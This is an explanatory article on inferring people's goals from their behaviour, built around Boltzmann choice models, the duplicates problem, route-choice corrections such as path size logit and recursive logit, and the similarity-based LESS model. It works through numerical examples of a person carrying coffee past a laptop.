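# Using similarity between trajectories to infer human goals from behaviour

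## What does it mean to infer a person's goals from what they do?

Goal inference means working out what someone wants from a record of what they did. Psychologists study how people do this with one another. Researchers in robotics and machine learning try to get machines to do it, largely because writing the goal down as a formula works badly outside simple tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It is hard to express either task as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough version of that function will often score well on it without doing what its owner wants.

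The usual approach treats behaviour as a choice. The person picked one of several possible actions, presumably because it served their goals about as well as any of the others. A machine with a good enough model of how people choose can infer those goals from the choice. Most such models consider only how good each option is for the person. A smaller body of work also considers how similar the options are to each other.

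### The mug and the laptop

Someone is carrying a full mug of coffee across a room, and a table with an open laptop on it is in the way. On the right the floor is open, so there are several routes round the table, a few centimetres apart, that all pass close to the laptop. On the left a bookcase leaves space for only one route. The person takes this route, which is longer than the others but keeps the coffee well clear of the laptop.

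Roboticists have used very similar tasks. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) had twelve people guide a robot arm by hand as if it were carrying a coffee mug, once keeping it low over a table, once keeping it away from a laptop and once away from their own bodies.

The walk across the room is a *trajectory*: a whole course of behaviour, which a machine stores as a sequence of states (where the person and the mug are at each moment) and usually of actions too. A *feature* is a measured property of a trajectory. Two will do here, the clearance between mug and laptop at the closest point and the length of the walk. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each trajectory, or to each state along it, and stands for what the person wants. The simplest kind is a weighted sum of features, which is the form Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement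 Learning*, assumed for an expert whose task a machine has to learn:

R(trajectory) = w · features = (w₁ × clearance) + (w₂ × length)

The machine is given the features and has to infer the weights, w. Separating them is useful because weights change much more readily than features. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot's owner who on some days wants a favourite mug kept close to the table, in case it slips, and on other days wants it held well above the table because steam from a meal is interfering with the robot's sensors. A full mug should stay away from the laptop, but an espresso can go right beside it to leave the rest of the table free. Height above the table and distance from the laptop remain relevant features throughout, but their weights change sign.

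Some models assign a reward to each step rather than to the whole trajectory, and the sum of these rewards is called the *return*. Many models also discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its value, and a reward two steps later counts for 0.81. Christiano and colleagues leave discounting out, and note that this could amount to modelling the person as indifferent to when things happen within a short clip.

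Evidence about the weights can come in several forms. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person produces to show what they want, such as the walk to the left. The formulas below treat a walk the same way even if the person didn't intend it as a lesson. If the machine plays two recorded walks and a person says which is better, the answer is a *comparison*. If it plays three and the person says which two are most alike, regardless of how good they are, the answer is a *similarity judgement*. A *reward signal* is a number attached to a step or a trajectory. It can be a person's score, such as seven out of ten, or the output of a designer's formula. Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, notes that the signal most often comes from a formula, which a person programs to map observations and actions to rewards.

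### From rewards to choices

Nobody picks the best option every time, so the model has to leave room for error. The Boltzmann choice rule does this by making better options exponentially more likely:

P(trajectory) = exp(β × R(trajectory)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × R(option)) over every option in the choice set

The *choice set* contains the options the model assumes the person chose from. The *rationality coefficient*, β, measures how reliably the person picks higher-reward options. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best one. This is a *reward-only choice model* because the only property of an option that enters the formula is its reward.

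In *LESS is More*, Bobu and colleagues trace the exponential form of the rule to Luce's axiom of choice, from mathematical psychology, under which the probability of choosing an option is its share of the total desirability of all the options. Taking desirability to be the exponential of reward gives the formula above. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) instead start from knowing only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. The Boltzmann rule is the maximum-entropy distribution that fits this knowledge, which means it adds no other assumptions, and a wider margin gives a lower β. The rule is therefore a reasonable default for someone who knows very little about the chooser, though neither derivation shows that people choose this way.

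With just two options, A and B, the rule reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, the standard one for comparisons:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × [R(A) − R(B)]))

Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting how often one player beats another from the difference in their points. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the prediction. Doubling both rewards while halving β doesn't change it either, so comparisons under this model can't determine the scale of the reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had to set the scale themselves in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They rescaled their learned reward every 100,000 steps because the training of the game-playing agent was very sensitive to the reward's size.

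The choice set, meaning the options the person chose from, needs as much care as the formula. In a comparison, the machine shows the person both options, so the choice set is known. In a demonstration, the person chose among everything they could have done, and the machine has to estimate what those options were. Jeon and colleagues point out that an implicit choice set lets the person search through options that no one could list for them, but the inference about the reward may suffer if the machine's estimate of the set is wrong.

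### One update in numbers

To learn from a choice, the machine starts with a belief about which reward function the person has and applies Bayes' rule:

new belief in R ∝ old belief in R × P(what the person did, if R is right)

Suppose for now that there is one route on each side of the table, and that the machine considers only two kinds of person, careful and hurried. The careful person gives each metre of clearance from the laptop a weight of 2 and each metre of walking a weight of −1. The hurried person also gives walking a weight of −1, but gives clearance a weight of 0. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives the following.

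| | Left route | Right route |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance from the laptop | 2 m | 1 m |
| Length of the walk | 5 m | 4 m |
| Reward for a careful person, w = (2, −1) | −1 | −2 |
| Reward for a hurried person, w = (0, −1) | −5 | −4 |
| Chance that a careful person takes it | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Chance that a hurried person takes it | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The machine starts with a probability of 0.5 for each possibility, then observes the person go left. The probability that the person is careful becomes (0.5 × 0.73) ÷ (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27), or 0.73. It rises to 0.88 after a second walk to the left and to 0.95 after a third. If the machine had initially assumed that one person in five is careful, the first walk would have raised the probability from 0.20 to 0.40, so hurry would still have been more likely.

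The machine can use the same belief to predict the next walk. Before the first walk, it gave the left route a probability of 0.5. After it, the machine averages the predictions for the two possible people, weighting each by that person's probability, and gives the left route a probability of 0.61 (0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27).

How much the machine learns from each walk depends on β. If it assumes the person is more reliable and sets β = 3, one walk to the left raises its probability to 0.95, the level that took three walks before. At β = 0 it learns nothing, however many walks it observes. As β grows without limit, the choice becomes a constraint that rules out any reward function scoring the right-hand route above the left.

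The update also divides belief only among the candidates on the list. Perhaps the person likes to walk past the window on the left. A reward function that favours passing the window would explain the walk as well as carefulness does, but the update can't assign it any belief if the only candidates are "careful" and "hurried".

The machine would have computed the same numbers if it had shown the person recordings of the two walks and asked which was better. But for someone actually crossing the room, the choice set should include all the right-hand routes, and the Boltzmann rule then gives the same walk a different probability (the duplicates problem).

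### Where the method came from

Psychologists came to this calculation as a theory of how people understand each other's actions. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) proposed that observers have a model of how agents act rationally towards goals, and invert it. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared the theory with people's judgements in detail. In its first experiment, sixteen participants watched a dot move through a small maze with three marked goals and a wall, which sometimes had a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. While the dot was on roughly the shortest path to both goal A and goal B, they divided their ratings between the two. Once it had passed the wall and stepped towards one of them, they clearly favoured that goal, and the Bayesian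 model's ratings shifted in much the same way.

The version that fitted best in that experiment allowed the dot to change its goal along the way, and it did better than a rule of thumb that looked only at the last move. The paper's opening example shows why it matters to allow for changing goals. A woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished one errand and started the next. A model with a single fixed goal can explain her turn only as noise, i.e. a low β. The experiment used simple mazes and few participants, so it supports the theory for simple displays but doesn't establish how well the theory applies to behaviour on a real street.

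In machine learning, the same inversion is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. It looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds good behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified the window-lover difficulty as a key issue: a large set of reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal. They used a rule of thumb, preferring a reward function that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead put a probability distribution over the whole set, as in the worked example. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008) built a probabilistic model for noisy data on how people drive, and used it to infer preferences between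 routes, and even destinations, from partly completed trips.

People cannot demonstrate what they cannot do. A robot with many joints and a very non-human shape is hard to steer through a backflip, but people can still tell a good backflip from a bad one. Christiano and colleagues therefore had people compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and fitted a reward function to the answers with the Bradley-Terry model. Earlier researchers had also learned from comparisons of trajectories, but on smaller problems. In this study, people took three to five seconds per answer on average, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach new behaviours such as the backflip. The Bradley-Terry model implies that errors vanish as the difference in reward between two clips grows. Human raters keep making some mistakes even when the difference is large, so Christiano and colleagues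 assumed that one answer in ten is random.

### Two meanings of "reward alone"

The phrase "learning from reward alone" can mean two things that are easy to run together.

The term "reward-only" can describe the model of the chooser. In the worked example, the machine observed a walk and no rewards, but its model of the walker was reward-only because clearance and length affected the choice only through R. Such a model treats two right-hand routes a few centimetres apart as no more alike than a left-hand route and a right-hand one.

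A machine whose only evidence is scores, such as "left 8, right 5", may not need a model of choice at all. The usefulness of this approach depends on how informative the scores are and whether people can provide them. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons partly because people found them easier to give than scores in some domains. A score also need not be treated as conclusive evidence of what someone wants. Jeon and colleagues treat even a designer's reward formula as evidence about the reward the designer had in mind.

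A method can rely on reward alone in its choice model or in the data it collects without doing both. Christiano and colleagues used a choice model based only on reward, but collected no scores from people. A machine could instead collect only scores and then assume that similar walks deserve similar scores. So evidence that a choice model should account for similarity would not count against using scores as data, and the weaknesses of scores do not count against the Boltzmann rule.

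### Where similarity comes in

Similarity between trajectories has three quite different uses in this literature.

One place to use similarity between trajectories is inside the choice model. LESS, the model from *LESS is More*, keeps the exponential of the reward but gives less weight to each trajectory that has many close alternatives. In this model, the person with the mug has closer to two options, left and right, than one option on the left and many on the right.

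Researchers can also ask people directly about similarity. In *SIRL*, Bobu and colleagues show people three robot trajectories and ask which two are most alike. Someone might pair two that look different on the screen because both stay low over the table and far from the laptop. The answer is evidence about which features the person pays attention to. It does not show whether being near the laptop is good or bad, so the method still needs preference comparisons afterwards to learn the reward.

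Similarity can also take the place of the reward. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) describes a system that condenses the trajectories people preferred into a single encoding, a list of numbers, and rewards new behaviour for being close to it. Christiano and colleagues mention a related method from 2012 that took the reward to be the distance to an unknown target behaviour. In the mug example, the machine would keep a few walks that the person had approved of and score each new walk by its resemblance to them. A new walk round the left of the table could score well without the machine having inferred that the laptop was the reason.

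## Why do similar options mislead a model that counts only reward?

The earlier calculation assumed one route on each side of the table, but the room has several on the right. When the machine includes them all in the choice set, it treats a walk to the left as stronger evidence of what the person wants and a walk to the right as weaker evidence, even though the person's preferences haven't changed. This happens because the Boltzmann rule keeps an assumption from Luce's choice rule.

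### Luce's axiom and Debreu's objection

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. This property is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Knies, Lorca and Melo (2021), in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, state it for routes through a road network. If a small choice set contains A and B, and a larger one contains the same options and some others, then

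P(A from small set) ÷ P(B from small set) = P(A from large set) ÷ P(B from large set)

The Boltzmann rule always satisfies this. The probabilities of A and B have the same sum underneath them, so the sum cancels:

P(A) ÷ P(B) = exp(β × [R(A) − R(B)])

The right-hand side does not depend on any third option, so a new option takes probability from all the existing ones in proportion to their previous shares.

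The economist Gérard Debreu objected to this in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example used a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony under different conductors. Suppose a listener choosing between the Debussy and either Beethoven recording picks the Debussy three times in five, and doesn't mind who conducts. The axiom fixes the odds at 3 to 2 against each Beethoven, so when all three are available the chance of picking the Debussy drops to 3/7, or 0.43. It therefore predicts that adding a second recording of the same symphony will make a listener who preferred Debussy choose Beethoven more often than not. It seems more natural to expect the listener to keep picking the Debussy three times in five, or nearly, and to split the remaining choices between the two Beethovens.

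This is the *duplicates problem*: adding a copy of an option, or something very like it, changes the predictions far more than it should.

### One route on the left, three on the right

The same thing happens in reverse when a machine infers preferences from choices. Suppose the machine sets β = 1 and considers three kinds of person, each with a prior probability of one third. One prefers the left by a reward of ln 3 (about 1.1), one is indifferent, and one prefers the right by the same amount. Using ln 3 keeps the arithmetic simple because exp(ln 3) = 3.

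| | Prefers left | Indifferent | Prefers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the left route | ln 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of each right route | 0 | 0 | ln 3 |
| exp(reward), left | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| exp(reward), each right route | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum over the four routes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Chance of going left | 3/6 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| Chance of one particular right route | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/10 = 0.30 |

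The person goes left. Because the priors are equal, the machine finds the posterior probabilities by dividing each chance of going left by their total, 0.85. This gives 0.59 for "prefers left", 0.29 for "indifferent" and 0.12 for "prefers right". If the person instead takes one of the right-hand routes, the total is 0.72 and the posteriors are 0.23, 0.35 and 0.42.

If each side had only one route, the two results would have mirrored each other. The table below compares the posteriors for different numbers of right-hand routes, in the order "prefers left", "indifferent", "prefers right".

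| Right-hand routes in the choice set | After a walk to the left | After a walk to the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.59, 0.29, 0.12 | 0.23, 0.35, 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.68, 0.24, 0.08 | 0.32, 0.34, 0.35 |

With thirty right-hand routes, the machine learns almost nothing from seeing the person go right. According to the model, all three kinds of person would almost certainly go right, simply because most of the routes are on the right.

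Watching for longer doesn't fix this. Suppose an indifferent person thinks of the choice as left or right, and over ten walks goes left five times and right five times. With three right-hand routes in its choice set, the machine assigns a probability of 0.80 to "prefers left" and 0.19 to "indifferent". Further evenly split walks make it more confident that the person prefers left.

### Why the number of routes says nothing about taste

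Three options with the same reward R contribute 3 × exp(R) to the sum, which equals exp(R + ln 3). The three right-hand routes together therefore act as a single route with a bonus of ln 3, which is the size of the error. The model predicts that someone who prefers the left by ln 3 will go left half the time, so it infers that preference from a person who does go left half the time.

Economists derive the Boltzmann rule in a way that explains the bonus. They suppose that each option's appeal is its reward plus a random term, which covers whatever the model leaves out, and that the person takes the option with the highest total. If the random terms are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann rule. (Economists call the rule *multinomial logit* and reward *utility*.) Three right-hand routes get three draws, and the highest of three draws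 tends to be higher than a single draw.

That is hard to defend for routes a few centimetres apart. The view from the window and the feel of the rug are nearly the same on all of them, so whatever the model leaves out should raise or lower their appeal together. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2020) makes the same point about road networks, where routes probably share attributes that the researcher hasn't observed, which makes their random terms correlated.

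The number of routes also depends on the furniture and on how the programmer divides the floor, rather than on the person. A floor divided into one-centimetre steps has many more right-hand routes than one divided into ten-centimetre steps, so two engineers could record the same walk, use the same model and priors, and reach different conclusions about what the walker wants.

Bobu and colleagues argue that such lopsided choice sets are normal for robots, because the space of possible movements is continuous but has edges. A movement through open space has close neighbours in every direction, while one that passes between two obstacles or takes the arm near the limit of its joints has few.

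### Overlapping roads

Transport researchers met the problem when they tried to infer from people's journeys how much those people mind delay, hills or traffic. Knies and colleagues illustrate it with a small network, following a 1999 example by Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire. One road leads straight to the destination and has a reward of −2. Another has a reward of −1.9 and then forks into two short streets to the destination, each with a reward of −0.1. All three routes have a total reward of −2, so the Boltzmann rule gives each a probability of 1/3. Knies and colleagues think it more sensible to give the separate road 1/2 and the other two routes 1/4 each, because those two are the same road for 95% of the way.

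*A Microscopic Decision Model for Route Choice and Event-Driven Revisions* (2018) describes two ways to account for overlap between routes. Researchers can add a correction to the rewards of overlapping routes or allow the random terms of those routes to be correlated.

The *path size logit* adds a correction. It gives each route a path size, between 0 and 1, that falls as the route shares more of its length with others:

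path size = the sum, over the route's segments, of (segment cost ÷ route cost) × (1 ÷ number of routes using the segment)

P(route) ∝ (path size)^s × exp(β × R(route))

The exponent s sets the strength of the correction, and researchers estimate it from data. A route that shares no road with the others has a path size of 1 and keeps its full weight. In the example, each forked route has a path size of (1.9/2 × 1/2) + (0.1/2 × 1) = 0.525. With s = 1, the separate road gets a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.525 + 0.525) = 0.488, and each forked route gets 0.256. This is close to the sensible answer, and it would be closer if the fork came later. With s = 0 there is no correction, and with s = 2 the correction is too strong, giving the separate road 0.64.

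*Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018) shows that several corrections in the literature are all logits with a logarithmic term added to the reward. Path size logit is still in use. In *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026), Qian, Yin and colleagues started with 89,259 trips on shared e-bikes and used path size logit to estimate how much riders value features such as bike lanes, trees and gentle slopes. These estimates correspond to the weights on clearance and length in the mug example.

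A weakness of this correction is that path size depends on which routes the researcher puts in the choice set. Suppose the researcher adds a long detour that starts along the 1.9 road. Nobody would take it, but three routes now use that road, so the path size of each sensible forked route drops from 0.525 to 0.367. With s = 1, the separate road's probability rises from 0.49 to about 0.58. Later versions of the model reduce the influence of long or unlikely routes. One of them, the adaptive path size logit, weights each competing route by its own probability of being chosen, so researchers have to solve for all the probabilities at once instead of calculating each one directly from a formula. Knies and colleagues object that these corrections have no basis in how travellers behave, which makes their parameters hard to interpret.

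For the person with the mug, the correction works only if the routes share segments. If the three right-hand routes shared nearly all their length, each would have a path size of about 1/3. With s = 1, their combined weight would be that of one route, and the posteriors after a walk to the left would return to about 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. But parallel routes a few centimetres apart share no segments, so each has a path size of 1 and the correction has no effect. For free movement, the model needs a measure of how close two trajectories are, which LESS supplies.

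### Choosing one street at a time

A city has far too many routes to list, so researchers who use path size logit have to generate a plausible selection, and a poor selection can badly distort the estimated weights. Zimmermann and Frejinger simulated travellers on a network with fifteen possible routes and gave them a true weight of −2 on travel time. They fitted an ordinary logit to the trips using a list of only five routes, adding the traveller's actual route wherever the list lacked it. The fitting procedure failed to converge, and the weight came out at +3.35, which would mean that travellers preferred longer travel times. This happened because the missing routes were added only for trips on which somebody took them, so they were chosen every time they were listed. With all fifteen routes listed, the estimate was −2.15.

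*Recursive logit*, which Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlström proposed in 2013, does without the list. The traveller chooses one street at each junction, taking into account the reward of the street and the value of the junction it leads to. The value of a junction is the total reward the traveller can expect from there on:

value of a junction = μ × ln(the sum, over the streets leaving it, of exp([reward of the street + value of the next junction] ÷ μ))

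Here μ, the inverse of β, is the scale of the random terms, and in the basic model it is the same everywhere. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of the streets along it.

With μ = 1, the junction at the fork has a value of ln(2 × exp(−0.1)), or −0.1 + ln 2. At the start of the trip, the 1.9 road therefore has a value of −2 + ln 2, and the separate road has a value of −2. The extra ln 2 makes travellers twice as likely to take the 1.9 road, so they choose it with probability 2/3 and the separate road with probability 1/3. Those on the 1.9 road then split equally at the fork, so each of the three routes has a probability of 1/3.

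Recursive logit also gives the uncorrected answer because, as Zimmermann and Frejinger explain, it is equivalent to an ordinary logit over every possible route. It removes the need to list the routes but does not correct for similar ones.

*Nested recursive logit* (Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger, 2015) lets the scale μ vary from place to place. A small μ at the fork means travellers have few hidden reasons to care which of the two short streets they take. The bonus for having two streets is now μ × ln 2. The separate road's probability rises to 0.41 at μ = 0.5 and 0.48 at μ = 0.1, and it approaches 1/2 as μ approaches zero.

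Knies and colleagues remove the bonus differently. They subtract κ × ln(number of onward streets) from the value of each junction, on the theory that people find it tiresome to choose among many options. At κ = 1 this cancels the ln 2 exactly and gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. When they fitted the model to 1,832 car trips in the Swedish town of Borlänge, the estimate of κ was 0.20, or 0.62 if the model also included a correction for shared streets. These results support some correction, but the estimate depends too much on the rest of the model for us to tell how large the correction should be.

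### The same model in inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method, which infers drivers' preferences from their routes, appeared five years before recursive logit. Zimmermann and Frejinger describe the two models as equivalent, but their computations differ. Ziebart and colleagues approximate the values of the junctions, while recursive logit gets them exactly by solving a system of linear equations. Neither model allows for correlation between the random terms of similar routes, so a robot that learns from demonstrations by the maximum-entropy method also has the duplicates problem.

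In their August 2026 review of both fields, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai set out the conditions for the equivalence. Each action must lead to a known next state, rewards must add up along the route without discounting, and the traveller must be certain to reach the destination eventually. They also caution that "correlation" has several meanings in this work. It can mean that two routes share a street, that one traveller has the same habits on every trip, or that many travellers get in each other's way. They want researchers to say which of these a model represents and to name a test that would distinguish it from a model with independent options.

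Much recent work has focused instead on more flexible reward functions. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) used neural networks to let the reward depend on the destination and other circumstances of the trip, and predicted the routes of Shanghai taxis better than conventional models did. Better prediction doesn't show that the inferred preferences are right, though. In the room with the laptop, a reward function with a spurious ln 3 in favour of the left would perfectly predict an indifferent person's walks, but only until somebody moved the bookcase and opened more routes on the left.

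Another recent approach, perturbed utility route choice, models the flow of travellers along each street. According to *A perturbed utility route choice model* (2021), routes that overlap more are closer substitutes in this model, and the modeller doesn't have to list the routes. Tran and colleagues note that many combinations of individual routes can produce the same flows, so the flows don't necessarily reveal any one traveller's reward.

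### When the simple model is good enough

Luce's axiom is reasonable when the options are distinct. If someone picks the only vegetarian dish from a menu that also has a curry, a fish pie and a steak, they have turned down three different dishes, so we can reasonably infer more from the choice than if the steak had been the only alternative. But if the other three dishes are the same steak with different garnishes, the number of options adds no evidence.

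The simple model is also much easier to use. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, says that probit models, which allow correlated random terms, are arguably more realistic, but it focuses on logit because people can often do the calculations by hand and the algorithms are faster on large networks. For one study of cyclists' routes, Zimmermann and Frejinger report that estimation took one hour for recursive logit and 336 hours for the nested version.

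Independence also lets researchers estimate the weights from a sample of the options, as long as they correct for how they drew the sample. This works because the odds between two options don't depend on the others. Researchers can't use this shortcut with a model in which every option affects the odds between every other pair.

When duplicates are obvious, a researcher can keep the simple model and merge them first, for instance by treating three routes bunched together to the right of the table as one option. This is harder when routes fill the whole floor, because each one is nearly identical to its neighbours while the outermost two may be metres apart, so there is no natural place to divide them into separate options.

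## How does a choice model that measures similarity work, and does it fit people better?

LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections) uses the distance between trajectories to correct for similarity, so unlike path size logit, it works even when routes share no segments. Bobu and colleagues adapted it from a rule economists devised for options, such as buses and trains, that have a few distinct properties.

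### Pick an attribute, then an option

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, treat each option as a bundle of *attributes*. The person first picks an attribute that at least one option has, then picks one of the options that have it. Both steps follow Luce's formula, so the probability of an option is a sum over its attributes:

P(option) = the sum, over the option's attributes, of (value of the attribute ÷ total value of all attributes on offer) × (the option's intensity ÷ total intensity of that attribute over all options)

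The *intensity* is a whole number that measures how strongly an option has an attribute. In the examples here, it is 1 if the option has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a traveller can take a train or any of three buses that differ only in colour. Being a bus has a value of 3 and being a train has a value of 2. If only one bus is running, the traveller takes it with probability 3/5, or 0.6. If all three are running, they split that 0.6 equally, so each bus has a probability of 0.2 and the train's probability stays at 0.4. With the same values, Luce's rule would lower the train's probability to 2/11, or about 0.18.

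Options can also share some attributes and differ in others. In another of Gul and colleagues' examples, a traveller has no preference between two cities and can choose from three airlines. One airline flies to both cities, and each of the other two flies to only one. If only the large airline and one small airline are available, the traveller chooses the large one with probability 3/4, because it gets all the trips to the city that only it serves and half the trips to the other. When all three are available, that probability falls to 1/2. Luce's rule, fitted to the two-airline choices, would give 3/5.

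The *attribute rule* keeps a weaker version of Luce's independence. Suppose options C and D share no attributes with sets A or B. If people are more likely to choose from A than from B when the alternative is C, the same must be true when the alternative is D. The rule also requires that removing a duplicate leaves the probabilities of unrelated options unchanged. Gul and colleagues prove that, if the available options are varied enough, the attribute rule is the only rule that meets both requirements.

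In this theory, a red bus is a duplicate of a yellow one if swapping them never changes how often people pick anything else. For a traveller who cares about colour, the buses aren't duplicates, however alike they are mechanically. Attributes therefore depend on the person choosing, and the theory infers them from choices, whereas LESS needs somebody to supply the features in advance.

### From attributes to distances

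LESS gives each trajectory a single attribute, its complete list of feature values, and sets the value of that attribute to exp(β × R). If the three right-hand routes had exactly the same clearance and length, they would have the same attribute. The person would choose between left and right according to reward and then, if they chose right, take one of the three routes at random.

In a continuous space, two routes almost never match exactly. Each would then have an attribute of its own, and the attribute rule would turn back into the Boltzmann rule. Bobu and colleagues therefore replace exact matching with a similarity that fades with distance, using a *Gaussian kernel*:

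similarity(A, B) = exp(−(distance between the features of A and B)² ÷ 2σ²)

Two trajectories with identical features have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as their features move apart. The *bandwidth*, σ, sets how fast it falls. Adding up a trajectory's similarity to every trajectory in the choice set, itself included, measures how crowded its neighbourhood is:

S(A) = the sum of similarity(A, B) over every B in the choice set

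The probability of a trajectory is then its exponentiated reward divided by this crowding, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(A) = [exp(β × R(A)) ÷ S(A)] ÷ the sum of exp(β × R(B)) ÷ S(B) over every B in the choice set

Dividing by S(A) is the same as subtracting ln S(A) from β × R(A). So LESS is a logit with a logarithmic correction to the reward, like several of the models for overlapping roads.

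Because each trajectory has only one attribute, LESS handles copies better than partial overlap. Suppose LESS represents the three airlines by two features, one for each city. In a choice between two airlines, the crowding is the same for both and cancels, so fitting LESS to those choices gives the large airline three times the value of a small one. When all three are available, LESS can lower the large airline's probability from 0.60 to about 0.565, but no bandwidth lowers it to the 0.50 that the attribute rule gives.

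### The walk round the table again

In the three-hypothesis example, the left route has a crowding of about 1, and each of the three right-hand routes has a crowding of about 3. LESS gives the following:

| | Prefers left | Indifferent | Prefers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected weight of the left route | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected weight of each right route | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Sum over the four routes | 4 | 2 | 4 |
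| Chance of going left | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Chance of one particular right route | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Posterior after a walk to the left | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Posterior after a walk to the right | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The two posteriors are again mirror images, as they were with one route on each side. Thirty right-hand routes would give the same result as three, provided all thirty were near copies of one another.

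The correction also fixes the inference from repeated walks. When an indifferent person goes left five times in ten, the reward-only model assigns a probability of 0.80 to "prefers left". LESS assigns 0.68 to "indifferent" and 0.16 to each of the other possibilities. After twenty evenly split walks, LESS assigns 0.90 to "indifferent".

### Over-learning and under-learning

Bobu and colleagues describe the reward-only model as learning too much from behaviour in sparse regions of the choice set, where few alternatives are nearby, and too little from behaviour in dense ones. A Bayesian update doesn't depend on how unlikely the behaviour was overall, so the low probability the model gives a walk to the left can't by itself explain a large update. If every hypothesis made the walk half as likely, the posterior would stay the same.

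What matters is the ratio between hypotheses. For "prefers left" against "prefers right", the odds after a walk are

posterior odds = prior odds × (ratio of the exponentiated rewards of the route taken) × (inverse ratio of the two sums over the choice set)

The crowding of the route taken cancels because it is the same under both hypotheses, so the two models can differ only in the last term. After a walk to the left, the exponentiated rewards favour "prefers left" by 3 to 1. LESS has a sum of 4 under both hypotheses, so the odds stay at 3 to 1. The reward-only model has a sum of 6 under "prefers left" and 10 under "prefers right", which raises the odds to 5 to 1. After a walk to the right, LESS gives odds of 3 to 1 for "prefers right", but the reward-only model gives only 1.8 to 1. The extra routes increase the sum most under the hypothesis that rates them highly, which makes choosing a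 different route look like stronger evidence than it is.

Whether the pattern holds depends on which hypotheses the machine is comparing. Suppose there is also one route through the kitchen, and the machine is comparing two candidate people. The first likes staying in the room, and values the left route and each right-hand route three times as much as the kitchen route. The second prefers the kitchen route, and values it three times as much as any other. The person goes left. LESS favours the first candidate by about 2.1 to 1, and the reward-only model does so by about 1.6 to 1. The reward-only model learns too little from the choice of a route with no close neighbours, because the candidate who fits that choice also places a high value on the many similar routes on the right.

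### How near counts as near

The repaired example treated the right-hand routes as exact copies. If they instead pass 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres from the laptop, and the left route passes 2 metres from it, the predicted probability that an indifferent person goes left depends on the bandwidth. The probabilities below assume that similarity is based on clearance alone.

| Bandwidth σ | Chance of going left |
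|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.25 |
| 10 cm | 0.38 |
| 30 cm | 0.48 |
| 1 m | 0.30 |
| 3 m | 0.26 |

LESS treats each right-hand route as unlike its neighbours when σ is one centimetre, and all four routes as much the same when σ is three metres. In both cases, the result is 0.25, as it is under the Boltzmann rule. The correction works only when σ is larger than the gaps within a group of similar routes and smaller than the gap between groups.

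Statisticians have standard ways to choose σ because S is, up to a constant, a *kernel density estimate*. This measures how tightly data points cluster by putting a small bump around each one and adding up the bumps. One common method removes each point in turn, estimates the density there from the rest, and keeps the σ that gives the removed points the highest average density. Simpler rules of thumb calculate σ from the number of points and their spread.

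These methods use only the trajectories in the choice set, so they don't measure which routes the person regards as the same. They also tend to give a smaller σ as the number of trajectories grows. For a single feature, a standard rule of thumb shrinks σ by a factor of about 2.5 when the sample grows from 100 trajectories to 10,000. But whether a person sees two routes round a table as the same presumably doesn't depend on how many routes a robot has sampled. An engineer could instead fit σ to choices that people have made, but would need data on those choices first.

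With σ fixed, LESS largely removes the effect of how finely the engineer divides the floor. Suppose the right-hand routes fill a band one metre wide, σ is ten centimetres, and the person is indifferent between routes. Eleven routes spaced ten centimetres apart then have the combined weight of 4.8 isolated routes, and 101 routes spaced one centimetre apart have the weight of 4.5. In the reward-only model, they would have the weight of 11 and 101. LESS corrects for the number of trajectories at each point in feature space, but a wide range of feature values still gets more probability than a narrow one, so the band outweighs the single route on the left by more than four to one. The value of σ determines how much of feature space counts as one option.

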